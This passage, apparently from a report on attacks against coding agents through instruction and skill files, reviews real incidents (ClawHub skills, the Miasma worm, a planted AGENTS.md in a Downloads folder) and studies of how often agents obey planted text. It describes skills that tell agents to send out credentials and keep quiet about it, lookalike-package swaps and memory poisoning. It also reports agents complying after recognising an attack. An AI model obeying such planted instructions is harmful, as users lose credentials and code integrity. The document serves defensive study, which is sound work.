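Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations, in which researchers planted the hostile file and ran the agent themselves. In 2026, security companies began to report files that real attackers had published or planted. Some contained instructions for a model to follow, and others contained configuration, such as hooks, that ran without a model. Nearly all the reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and several have headlines that overstate the findings.

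### Malicious skills on ClawHub, February 2026

ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, which many people use as a personal assistant. Claude Code and Cursor use the same kind of skill. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill file on ClawHub without review. Snyk (2026), which sells security tools to developers, found that daily submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to more than 500 in early February.

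OpenSourceMalware.com was the first to document a coordinated campaign on the ClawHub registry, with more than 30 malicious skills. On 5 February, Snyk published ToxicSkills, a scan of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another registry, skills.sh. Snyk's reviewers confirmed that 76 were malicious. These skills stole credentials, installed backdoors or sent data to outsiders. Eight were still available when Snyk published the scan.

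The title of the ToxicSkills post is misleading. It claims prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads, but 1,467 (36.82%) is the number of skills with any security flaw, including mistakes such as an access key left in the text. The scanner flagged prompt injection in only 2.6% of ClawHub's skills, and 76 skills, or 1.9% of the sample, were malicious.

All 76 of these skills contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. Many used their setup instructions to get an outside program onto the machine. The text had to get a model to follow it, but conventional malware did most of the damage. About a fifth of the skills fetched code or instructions from elsewhere each time they ran, so the publisher could change a skill's behavior after a reviewer had approved it.

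Some attacks also depended on persuading the user. Five days after ToxicSkills, Snyk (2026) described a fake Google integration on ClawHub. When a user asked OpenClaw to check their Gmail, the agent offered to install the skill. It then read the skill's instructions and asked the user to run an installer by hand. Agents normally pass on setup steps, so even a careful model might have done this. The user probably trusted the request more because it came from their own agent.

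Snyk also warns that malicious skills can alter SOUL.md, which holds an OpenClaw agent's identity, and MEMORY.md, which holds its memories. Such changes would outlast the skill, so Snyk advises users to check both files. Snyk does not say how many of the 76 skills made such changes. *ClawdPwned*, a research audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, names one that poisoned the agent's memory with attacker-controlled content. There is therefore little evidence of this kind of persistence on ClawHub, although the malicious skills themselves are well documented.

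*ClawdPwned* classified 49 skills as likely malicious, which is also 1.9%. Both audits flagged skills from the same two accounts, so the evidence for the campaign comes from more than one company. The matching percentages are weaker evidence, because the audits drew on the same ecosystem and may have examined many of the same skills. A few people may also account for much of the total. One account was responsible for more than 40 skills that followed a single pattern, and Snyk counted a skill again if someone republished it under a new name.

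The totals also depend on the scanner. Snyk reports that its most serious checks caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but its reviewers were checking the results of automated scans, so this figure reveals little about skills the scanner missed. *ClawMutiny*, an audit of 1,620 skills by another vendor, Oathe, put the leading scanner's miss rate at 91%. Neither figure measures how many people installed a malicious skill, and Snyk says it does not assume that every such skill led to a successful attack.

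### Files submitted to VirusTotal, spring 2026

In May, *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) described several files aimed at users of coding agents. The best-supported case was an editor task file in a project presented as a coding challenge. Someone first submitted it on 19 March to VirusTotal, a Google service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus products. Those products failed to detect it for several days.

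The task file made the editor download code and run it. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, verified that it was malicious, and Google linked it to a group it already tracked. The downloaded code closely resembled code from campaigns, often attributed to North Korea, that lure IT workers with supposed technical tests. Although the file was in Cursor's settings folder, the attack used an ordinary editor task and did not depend on a model.

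A second file was a skill that instructed the agent to send API keys and other credentials to an outside address and not to mention it. No antivirus product had flagged theLLM skill in nearly two months, which fits the warning about scanners in *Skill-Inject*.

Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra also found two unrelated settings files that sent Claude Code's traffic to outside services instead of Anthropic. The settings took effect without the model having to follow any instruction, and whoever ran those services could have read the user's prompts and source code. The files may not have been attacks, however. One of the services took payment in cryptocurrency through online marketplaces, so some users may have chosen it themselves, perhaps for a lower price.

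The number of skill files with risky or malicious instructions submitted to VirusTotal rose steadily from the start of 2026. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra caution that some of these files may not have been harmful. People were also using more skills and becoming more suspicious of them, and either change would increase submissions.

### The Miasma worm, June 2026

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one victim to the next. On 3 June, a worm called Miasma spread through npm and GitHub at the same time, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026). It published 57 malicious packages in more than 286 versions on npm and added files directly to other people's repositories on GitHub. SafeDep, which sells tools for detecting malicious packages, counted 121 affected repositories.

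SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* examines one compromised project, which provides tables for websites. The attacker's commit looked like a routine dependency update by GitHub's automation. It added a malicious program and five files that existed only to start it. The program searched the machine for credentials to cloud services, npm and GitHub, then uploaded what it found to public repositories the attacker had created. A worm can use stolen npm and GitHub credentials to spread to more projects.

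Across the whole campaign, SafeDep found seven kinds of configuration file that launched the same program:

- Three were for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor.
- One was for VS Code.
- Three were for package managers: npm for JavaScript, Composer for PHP and Bundler for Ruby.

The Composer and Bundler files came from other repositories, so the project with six added files did not contain all seven kinds.

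The small configuration files contained only the command that started the malicious code. Depending on the file, the command ran when somebody installed the project's dependencies, ran its tests, opened its folder or started an agent session. According to SafeDep, the developer's own tools ran the command, so the attack did not rely on altering a model's behavior. The main obstacle for the folder and session triggers was usually a one-time trust prompt, which SafeDep says developers click through without reading. Mindgard's tests suggest that developers who had already trusted a project might not have seen a prompt.

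The Miasma worm could be started by package managers and VS Code as well as by coding agents, so it did not need agents to spread. The agents' configuration files gave it more chances to run, particularly on the machines of people who opened a project with an agent but never installed or tested the project.

These files also make cleanup harder. A post on CoderLegion, a site for developers, describes a worm that planted a Claude Code hook. Deleting the poisoned package and clearing the package manager's cache left the hook on disk, and it ran again the next time someone started a session. According to the post, SafeDep, Sonar and StepSecurity each traced the same two files.

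Two other security companies, StepSecurity and JFrog, also analyzed Miasma's npm packages, so that part of the attack is well corroborated. The figure of 121 repositories is SafeDep's own, but the commits were public, so it is easier to check than a finding from a customer's machine. The number of developers who opened one of these repositories and lost credentials is unknown.

### A planted AGENTS.md in a Downloads folder, October 2026

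Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October, describes an alert on a customer's machine, where a coding agent was trying to install function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. The company's monitoring software stopped the installation before any code ran. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, attributes the package to MALFEX, a malware campaign that Checkmarx and CloudSEK had documented.

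Forever Security researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet traced the request to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes and was written for Codex. It contained instructions for the installation and for registering a new tool server in Codex's machine-wide settings. Codex would then have started that server in later sessions, whatever folder the user was working in, without the model having to follow the file's instructions again.

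Nobody knows how the file got onto the customer's machine. Forever Security claims in the title of its post that attackers are dropping instructions into Downloads folders from the web, but it has shown only that this is possible. The company built a web page that saved an AGENTS.md file to the visitor's machine without a click. The news site BleepingComputer tried the page and received a file with harmless text. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a download notification, while Brave asked first. The customer's file could have come from such a page, an unpacked archive or another program on the machine.

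The harm the installation would have caused is also unclear. David notes that MALFEX delivers malware to Windows systems, but the planted file relied on a tool found only on Macs. If the customer was using a Mac, the package might have installed without infecting it. The attempt to change Codex's settings would have been serious either way.

The success rates in news coverage come from tests that Forever Security ran afterward:

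| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile file | The attacker's AGENTS.md, unchanged | A CLAUDE.md that Forever Security wrote |
| Aim | Install and run a program | Redirect the agent's traffic and capture the user's login token |
| Reported success | More than 90% of attempts | About half of attempts |

In most of the Codex runs, the researchers replaced the real package with a harmless one that opened a calculator. They ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. David reports that they found Claude harder to fool than Codex, but the two rates can't establish this because the file and the task both differed. The Claude Code result also doesn't show that the attacker's own file would have worked on Claude Code.

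Some coverage confused the attack found in real use with the laboratory tests. The summary of *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) states that a planted file tricked Codex into installing malware. That happened in the laboratory, but the installation never ran on the customer's machine.

According to Forever Security, about half of its customers run a coding agent in their Downloads folder. Each customer is a company, so one employee doing this once would be enough for it to count. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions there. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. The attack works only if the user starts an agent in the folder that contains the file, so the introduction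 to Forever Security's post exaggerates when it claims that everyone who uses both a coding agent and a browser is exposed.

KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), a German trade report, notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so its post is also advertising, and that nobody has independently checked its figures. BleepingComputer's test confirmed that a web page can deliver the file, but did not establish what happened on the customer's machine or how often the agents followed its instructions.

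Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. It says the route is still open. OpenAI gave NVIDIA a similar answer in 2025, but the argument is weaker here because the malicious library in NVIDIA's case could already run code on the machine, whereas a web page normally can't. Operating systems ask before they run a program that came from the internet, and a harness could likewise ask before it loads an instruction file from Downloads. Few people keep a real project there, so the question would seldom interrupt anyone.

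### Other reports from late October 2026

In the week of 27 October, JFrog reported 42 repositories that contained malicious AGENTS.md files, according to Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026). Workloft, which runs an unattended agent with real credentials, cited the finding to explain a scanner it had built for its own use. Workloft does not say who planted the files, what instructions they contained, or whether any agent followed them. The files were prompt injections, so they could do harm only if a model acted on them.

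The campaign also used about 13 megabytes of padding to create oversized decoy files. Workloft does not explain their purpose. Miasma's malicious program was too large to appear in GitHub's code search, so searches could find affected repositories only by their small launcher files. If the padded files were the AGENTS.md files, Codex would have loaded only a tiny part of each under its default size limit.

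Workloft reports three campaigns of this kind that week, but one was an academic paper about instructions disguised to look like they come from a more trusted source. Another, GhostAction, used VS Code task files and automated build tasks. Those are commands, so GhostAction is closer to Miasma than to the files JFrog found.

Mitiga, another security vendor, reports finding instruction files in real use that told the agent to copy the developer's prompts to an outside operator. It compares them to a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. The attack relies on the model to send the prompts and needs no other malicious program on the machine, so an antivirus scan for one would find nothing.

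Attackers also used more conventional methods against users of coding agents. On 29 October, Cursor's extension marketplace offered backdoored Windows and macOS versions of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). An Anthropic employee said the copies on the company's own channels were safe. The extension was a malicious program, so the incident is not evidence about instruction files.

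### How common such attacks are

The published numbers count different things, and none of them is a number of victims.

| Case | What the attack depended on | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub skills | A model, and sometimes the user, following instructions | 76 of 3,984 skills (Snyk); 49 of 2,556 (*ClawdPwned*) |
| Coding-challenge task file | An editor running a task | One file |
| Miasma on GitHub | Developer tools running a command, sometimes after a trust prompt | 121 repositories |
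| Downloads folder | A model following instructions once, then configuration that runs by itself | One file on one machine |
| JFrog's repositories | A model following instructions | 42 repositories |

Only the ClawHub audits have a known total from which to estimate the share of malicious skills. They suggest that about one skill in fifty was malicious in early 2026, when the registry had little protection. The risk to a typical user could be much lower if few people installed those skills, or higher if the attackers promoted them well. This estimate doesn't apply to AGENTS.md files, which mostly come from a project's own developers.

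As a rough comparison, the 42 repositories JFrog found equal less than 0.1% of the more than 60,000 open-source projects that use AGENTS.md. But attackers may have created those repositories themselves, in which case they were never ordinary projects. JFrog would also have missed any hostile file its search was not designed to find.

The reporting is biased in both directions. Vendors have a commercial reason to present a flaw as an attack, as the title of ToxicSkills does. But a malicious instruction file may never trigger an alert, and the credential-stealing skill on VirusTotal went undetected for weeks. Vendors also search mainly where their own products operate. The cluster of reports in October 2026 could reflect more attacks, more people looking for them, or both.

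The evidence is strongest for configuration that runs commands. Several companies analyzed Miasma, and Mandiant confirmed the malicious task file. Attackers have also published hostile instructions for agents, but reports of agents obeying them outside a test are much rarer. The Downloads case is the clearest, because Forever Security's software caught the agent carrying out the planted instructions. The only public account comes from Forever Security.

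## How often agents obey planted instructions

Reports of real attacks seldom show how often agents obey hostile text, because there is usually nothing to report when an agent ignores it. Researchers can get closer to an answer by planting the text themselves and running the agent many times. They mostly use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent follows the planted instructions. The persistence rate is the share in which the text is still in the files at the end. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%, even for a single model in a single study.

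### AIShellJack, 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large test, run with an automated system called AIShellJack. The researchers took 314 attack commands, covering 70 ATT&CK techniques, from a public library that companies use to check their security software. For each test, they added a request to run one command to a popular rules file, opened a matching project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot, and asked the agent to refactor the code (reorganize it without changing what it does). Auto-approval was on, and the agent had three minutes.

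On one TypeScript project, the attack success rate ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4% for Cursor with automatic model selection. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the rate was 69.1% in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot, so the same model behaved differently in different harnesses.

Cursor ran the command in 116 of the 185 tests (62.7%) that used techniques ATT&CK lists under Persistence. Nobody checked whether the planted text stayed in the rules file, so this figure is not a persistence rate in the sense used above.

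Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, misreport these results. Their survey lists data exfiltration as the most successful category, at 84%, and persistence as the least successful, at 41%. In the original results, exfiltration had the lowest average of the eleven categories, 55.6%. The 84% and 41% are the highest and lowest rates across projects, editors and models, not categories.

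The test for success was lenient. A program compared the commands the agent had run with the expected command, and counted a success if at least a fifth of the expected command matched or if any part other than routine setup did. Liu and colleagues argue that an agent is already compromised if it runs even part of an attacker's command. They also checked 339 results by hand. The program had judged 99.1% of them correctly, but the agents had fully carried out the attack in only 89.6% of the successes. If that share held for every configuration, the range would fall to roughly 37% to 75%.

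The researchers ran each test once. With 314 tests per configuration, the averages are still reasonably stable, but the results can't show whether a particular command works every time or one time in three.

In a side experiment with 20 of the tests, the attack's success depended more on how the planted text presented its commands than on what the developer asked for. The attack succeeded in 15 to 19 tests when the researchers varied the developer's request, and in 0 to 19 when they varied the presentation of the same commands. The 83.4% success rate therefore applies to one particular text, and an attacker using a different one could do better or far worse.

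*Beyond the Payload* (2026) found that the developer's request does matter. Attacks succeeded most often when the developer asked the agent to run the project's tests, which was also when the agent was least likely to warn the developer. The two studies may disagree partly because agents in AIShellJack nearly always found the rules file, while those in *Beyond the Payload* did not always read the hostile file. AIShellJack also compared only five requests.

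A failed attack does not always mean that the agent refused. Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro ran only ordinary development commands in 44.9% of tests. It may have recognized the attack, or started on the refactoring and run out of time. Liu and colleagues did not record the agents' reasoning, so they could not tell which.

The attack also did not depend entirely on auto-approval. In a variation, the planted instruction was to write the command into the project's own code, which a developer would later run as part of normal work. The resulting code contained malicious patterns in 277 of 314 tests.

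### One model, 0% and 90%

The University of Washington study *Bad Memory*, from July 2026, used far fewer trials but looked more closely at what the agents did. Gadgil and colleagues built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with instruction files, notes and a small programming project. They tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Each test had one of three goals:

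- Credential theft: the planted text told the agent to put code that exposes the user's private login key into new programs. It was in the project's CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically.
- Vulnerable package: the text told the agent to install an old version of a common package with known security flaws. It was in a note on software preferences, which the agent had to choose to open.
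- Brand promotion: the text told the agent to recommend a particular credit card. It was in a file of general behavior rules, which the agent also had to open.

The user then asked for something ordinary, such as a new search algorithm or advice on everyday spending. The researchers ran each combination ten times and recorded these success rates:

| Goal | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
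|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Vulnerable package | 100% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Brand promotion | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Mean of the three | 63.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% | 60.0% |

Opus never exposed the key but installed the vulnerable package in nine of ten trials, probably because only the request involving the key looked dangerous. Code that reads a private key is suspicious whatever explanation comes with it. But developers ask for specific package versions every day, and the harm is visible only to someone who knows that this version has published flaws. Opus knew about the flaws, since it named them and chose a safe alternative in the one trial where it refused. In the other nine, it seems to have treated the installation as routine setup.

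The location of the text does not explain the result in any simple way. Opus refused the instruction in the file the harness loaded automatically and obeyed the one in a file it had to open itself. But each goal had its own file, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of its location. For the same reason, Gadgil and colleagues warn against comparing rates across the three goals.

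GPT-5.2 has the lowest mean, but this is poor evidence that it is safe. It never installed the vulnerable package, but it also did not recognize the instruction as hostile. In one case it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and told the user to install the package. The attack counted as a failure, even though the hostile text now had more authority and would load in every session.

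### What no successes in ten trials means

A rate of 0% from ten trials does not show that the model always refuses. Suppose the true success rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in ten trials is then (1 − p)¹⁰. The largest p for which this chance is still 5% is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

If a model never obeys the planted text in ten trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate of obeying is 26%. A model that obeyed 26% of the time would still produce that result in one experiment out of twenty, and it would have a 95% chance of obeying at least once in the next ten sessions. Researchers would need 59 trials in which the model never obeyed to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

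The evidence that Opus refuses the credential request is stronger than the table shows. Opus also refused it in all 60 sessions that included it in the other experiments in *Bad Memory*. If all 70 sessions are treated as independent repeats of the same test, the upper bound on how often Opus obeys falls to about 4%. That bound is somewhat optimistic because some sessions belonged to the same sequence and shared files.

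Rates in the middle of the range are also imprecise. Haiku obeyed the credential request in 80% of single sessions, but in 60% when the researchers repeated the test as the start of a longer sequence. With ten trials, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

### What happens to the text afterward

Gadgil and colleagues measured persistence rates over sequences of three sessions. The agent first did a task that gave it a chance to obey the planted text, then an unrelated task, then another task like the first. The researchers ran ten sequences for each model and goal, and checked at the end whether the text was still there.

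Opus had the highest mean persistence rate, 96.7%, although it obeyed in only 26.7% of the sessions that tested it. Haiku's persistence rate was 86.7%, GPT-5.5's was 73.3% and GPT-5.2's was 50.0%. (One sentence in the paper states that the text persisted more often with the Codex models, but its own figures show the opposite.)

Opus left the package instruction in place because it usually did not recognize the text as hostile. It recognized the other two instructions as hostile but let the user decide whether to remove them. In one published example, it identified the credit card rule as a probable injection, ignored it, recommended deleting the lines, and asked whether it should do so. The Codex models more often acted on their own. In most sequences, they replaced the credential instruction with a new rule against exposing secrets.

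It is hard to say which behavior is better. An agent that deletes instructions on suspicion will sometimes delete legitimate ones, and an attacker could exploit this to get a protective rule removed. Opus's caution works if a person reads and answers its warning. In an unattended session nobody does, and the text is still there when a cheaper model takes over. A user near a usage limit might switch to a model such as Haiku, which obeyed the credential request in most trials.

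The fictional workspace probably affected these rates, because its behavior file contained an instruction for agents to keep their own files up to date without asking permission. Agents in an ordinary project don't have that instruction, so they might leave hostile text in place even more often.

The sequences also show why a falling success rate can mislead. Haiku installed the vulnerable package in 80% of first sessions but only 10% of later ones, because the package was already installed. Its compliance with the credential request rose from 60% to 100%. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the code Haiku had written in the first session, which made writing the same code again look like normal practice in the project.

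### Swapping one package for another

Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Duke University tested a similar kind of harm on a much larger scale in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026). They planted instructions in rules files to use an attacker's lookalike in place of a well-known Python package. The lookalikes in the tests were harmless and came from a private copy of the package registry. The tests covered eight harnesses and thirteen models, with manual confirmation turned off.

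The looser of the two measures of success requires only that the agent's code imports the lookalike, while the stricter one also requires that the code runs and calls it. In the main tests, with five openly available models, success rates averaged 79.3% and 67.7%, respectively.

The planted text came from an automatic search that rewrote it over many rounds and kept the versions that worked best. In the same tests, a hand-written attack from earlier research scored only 15.0% on the looser measure. Most studies use a single hand-written text, so they may greatly understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

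The researchers then tried text from this search on commercial products, without adapting it to them. On the looser measure, Cursor's success rates were between 69% and 98%, depending on the package. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant, at 31% to 59%. For the package with the lowest rate, they read the record of all 87 tasks to find out what Claude Code had done:

- In 27 tasks, it used the lookalike. In three of these, it had identified the instruction as an attack and complied anyway.
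- In 33, it tried to use the lookalike, found that it was not installed, and went back to the real package.
- In 16, it refused because the instruction looked suspicious.
- In 11, it ignored the instruction without comment.

Claude Code at first followed the instruction in 60 of the 87 tasks, or 69%, more than twice the reported rate of 31%. More than half of those attempts failed only because the package was missing and the agent did not install it. An attacker whose package was already on the machine might have succeeded much more often.

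The harness also had a large effect. With the same model and planted text, the rate for a lookalike of NumPy, a mathematics package, was 15.9% in OpenCode and 94.6% in Aider. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in the harnesses' system prompts and in how they arrange the model's input. Li and colleagues found that harnesses also differ in the role in which they present project instructions, which is another possible cause. No published experiment has isolated the effect of the role on attacks through instruction files.

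Most of the Duke tasks were to write a short program from scratch. On 43 tasks that required changes across an existing project, the looser success rate was 18.6%. The researchers suggest that the planted text had less influence because it made up a smaller part of the context. Much professional programming is work on existing projects, so 18.6% may be a better guide to everyday risk than 79.3%, though it comes from far fewer tasks.

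Within one harness, more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, probably because they follow rules files more faithfully. *Bad Memory* found the reverse for credential theft, which the two stronger models always refused. These findings are compatible if more capable models are better both at following instructions and at recognizing obviously harmful ones. Such models would be more likely to follow an instruction to use a different package, since it rarely looks harmful.

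### Guidance toward insecure code

An attacker can also try to make an agent's code less secure in general by planting a file that presents safety checks as bad style. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested this on 36 C and C++ tasks. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with two Chinese models, Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent did every task without a hostile file, with a mild one and with a forceful one. The researchers checked whether the resulting code crashed on an input known to crash insecure versions.

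The hostile files had no consistent effect on code security. The share of secure code changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. Of 204 comparisons between code written with and without a hostile file, 30 differed in security. The file appeared to make the code worse in 15 of these and better in the other 15, as would be expected by chance.

Each agent did each task only once per condition, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Some of the code also shows signs of the files' influence. In one task, Claude Code told the user that it had left out extra checks because CLAUDE.md asked it to, and warned that the code could still fail on malformed input. That code was insecure, while the version written without the file was secure.

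Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. The other two models rarely did, even in the 18 sessions where they had identified it as an attack in their reasoning. Recognizing the attack did not reliably protect the code. In three of those 18 sessions, the code was less secure than the version written without the file, and in two it was more secure.

### Rules that agents save for later

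Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarmBench*, had the agent save the hostile text itself, whereas researchers had put it into the files in the studies so far. In the first session, the agent received a task along with a malicious rule, for example that future expense summaries should name a different destination for a payment. If the agent saved the rule to its memory, the researchers removed the original source, started a new session and asked for a related task. The attack counted as successful if the result used the attacker's choice.

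Researchers ran 288 cases three times each on OpenClaw and Claude Code, with two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In two thirds of the cases, the rule came from outside content such as an imported document. The reported success rates for these cases were between 59.4% and 76.4%.

Those percentages cover only the cases in which the agent had saved the rule. The published counts allow a calculation over all the cases, treating a rule that the agent did not save as a failed attack:

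| Agent and model | Saved the rule | Obeyed, of cases saved | Obeyed, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 480 of 576 | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 432 of 576 | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 528 of 576 | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 480 of 576 | 59.4% | 49.5% |

The ranking depends on the denominator. OpenClaw with Gemini has the highest rate when only saved rules are counted, but ties for second when all cases are counted.

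The agents saved the rules far more readily than the failed attempts in *Bad Memory* would suggest, partly because the first task explicitly asked them to adopt a workflow convention. If an agent did not save the rule, the researchers could prompt it once more. The results therefore apply mainly to users who ask an agent to learn from material they have not checked, and less to agents that come across hostile text during other work. In IssueTrojanBench, agents also often edited instruction files when the issue they were resolving told them to.

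In about 56% of the cases with a saved rule, averaged across the four configurations, the agent adopted the attacker's choice, completed the user's task and showed no odd behavior. A user who checked only whether the work was finished would not have noticed the attack. In a separate test on Claude Code with GPT-5, the success rate among saved rules fell only from 70% in the next session to 60% after four unrelated sessions.

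The 3,456 runs are weaker evidence than that many independent runs would be, because all the cases come from 24 templates and each configuration saved the same number of rules in all three repetitions. GPT-5 also judged the results, including its own.

### Results on newer models

The strongest models now available are newer than any in these studies. Several experiments from autumn 2026 used models closer to the current ones, but most put the hostile text in tool output or issues, where a model has more reason to reject it than in an instruction file.

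*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models carried out a malicious request when text in a tool's output imitated a user message, and how often they carried out the same request from the real user. Claude Opus 5 obeyed 29.7% of the forged messages and 28.6% of the real ones. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models also obeyed both kinds at similar rates. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed the forged messages about two thirds as often as the real ones.

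In a simpler test, where the attacker's requests were as ordinary as the user's, the forged messages succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The researchers assumed the attacker could insert any text without the tool filtering it, but not every real tool would allow this.

An instruction file needs no such disguise, because the harness already presents it with at least the user's authority. The rates for malicious requests from the real user may therefore be more useful here. They ranged from 28.6% to 66.6%, which suggests that a model can accept text as the user's and still refuse, or fail to complete, many such requests. The comparison is rough, because a standing rule about how to write code differs from a direct request to forward somebody's security code.

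*On Task, Off Track* (2026) shows how much the attacker's goal affects a model's apparent safety. On a standard set of agent tasks, a fixed malicious goal succeeded in less than 1% of first attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the goal was a wrong result closely related to the user's task, the rates rose to 13.7%, 3.4% and 5.4%. A vendor that tested only the fixed goal could truthfully report that its model resisted almost every attack. The Duke attack fits this pattern because a substitute package is close to what the user wanted.

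Real attackers may be less skilled than researchers. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, none of them in an instruction file. When they replayed the attacks against five models, four never complied, and the fifth, a small and fast model, complied with 19% of them. Forever Security ran the one published test of an AGENTS.md file written by an attacker. The success rate was much higher, but the test covered only one file.

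### Why the rates can't be ranked

A reader who lined up the headline figures might conclude that Cursor is twice as dangerous as Claude Code, or that agents became safer between 2025 and 2026. Neither follows, because the studies measured different things:

| Study | Where the hostile text was | What counted as success | Counted out of | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Rules file | The agent ran at least part of a command | All tests | 41.1% to 83.4% |
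| Gadgil and colleagues | Instruction file or a note it mentions | The agent did what the text asked | All trials | 0% to 100% |
| Wang, Jiang and colleagues, Claude Code and Cursor | Rules file | The code imported the lookalike package | Tasks where the agent normally used the real package | 31% to 98% |
| Wang, Feng and colleagues, outside content | Memory the agent had written | Later work used the attacker's choice | Cases where the agent saved the rule | 59.4% to 76.4% |
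| Edelman and colleagues, malicious requests | Tool output | The agent carried out the request | All requests | 22.0% to 61.7% |
| Nakibly and Babo | Issues and pull requests | The model complied | 43 real attacks | 0% to 19% |

The figures would not be comparable even on a common scale, because the attackers' effort ranged from a single hand-written request to an automated search, and a model that resists the first may be vulnerable to the second. Measuring a trend over time would require running the same tests on old and new models, and by then the makers might have trained the newer models on those tests.

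Comparisons within one study are safer, and some of them favor Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant combination in both *Beyond the Payload* and the Duke tests on commercial products, and Sonnet 4.6 was more selective than the OpenAI models in IssueTrojanBench. Not every Claude model did as well. Attacks on Haiku 4.5 had the highest average success rate in *Bad Memory*. Even Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 used the attacker's package in nearly a third of tasks or more in the Duke tests, depending on the package.

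## Protecting the integrity of instruction files

A file has integrity if only those entitled to change it have changed it. Protections for instruction files can establish up to three things: who wrote the file, whether it has changed since it was reviewed, and whether the person or program that changed it was authorized. Even all three together don't establish that the contents are safe. Suppose a senior developer copies a recommended rule from a forum into AGENTS.md, a colleague approves it, and nobody edits the file again. The file would pass all three checks, but the rule may still be hostile. A hostile rule doesn't have to be long or hidden. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Custom Instructions and Risks*, one visible line in Copilot's instruction file was enough to add a backdoor to a program.

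Someone has to read an instruction file and work out what an agent would do with it. Integrity checks make this review manageable by limiting who can change the file and showing when it needs another reading.

### Biba's rules

Kenneth Biba published the standard model of integrity in 1977. Every subject (a user or a running program) and every object (such as a file) has an integrity level, written i. The strict version of the model has three rules:

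- A subject s may read an object o only if i(s) ≤ i(o), known as "no read down".
- A subject s may write to an object o only if i(o) ≤ i(s), known as "no write up".
- A subject s may call on another subject t only if i(t) ≤ i(s). This prevents a less trusted program from getting a more trusted one to do its writing, as happens with a confused deputy.

The first two rules allow text to pass from object o₁ through a subject s into object o₂ only if i(o₂) ≤ i(s) ≤ i(o₁), so text can never move to a higher integrity level.

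Suppose a stranger's bug report has level 1 and AGENTS.md has level 3. An agent that reads the report must be at level 1 or below, and an agent that edits AGENTS.md must be at level 3 or above, so no agent may do both. Harnesses routinely let the same agent do both, which makes context privilege escalation possible.

Applying Biba's rules strictly would make a coding agent nearly useless, because it couldn't read a web page or an error message from an unfamiliar package. Letting it read such text but forbidding it to edit instruction files would still block many edits that the developer wants. Agents made about a quarter of the commits to instruction files that Zarzycki counted. For example, if a build fails because the test command has changed, the agent should record the new command, but it learned about the change from tool output, which is among the least trusted text in its context.

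Biba also described a looser version, in which a subject may read anything, but reading something less trusted lowers the subject to that level. An agent could start a session with the right to edit AGENTS.md and lose it on opening a web page. Codex has an option of this kind for its memories. According to Vaughan's commentary on Gadgil and colleagues, it stops sessions that used the web or an MCP server from generating memories. The drawback is that most sessions eventually read something from outside, often before the agent has learned anything worth saving.

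In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson proposed a model in which untrusted data can become trusted only through a procedure that someone has certified to check it. For an instruction file, the obvious procedure is human review.

### Required review of named files

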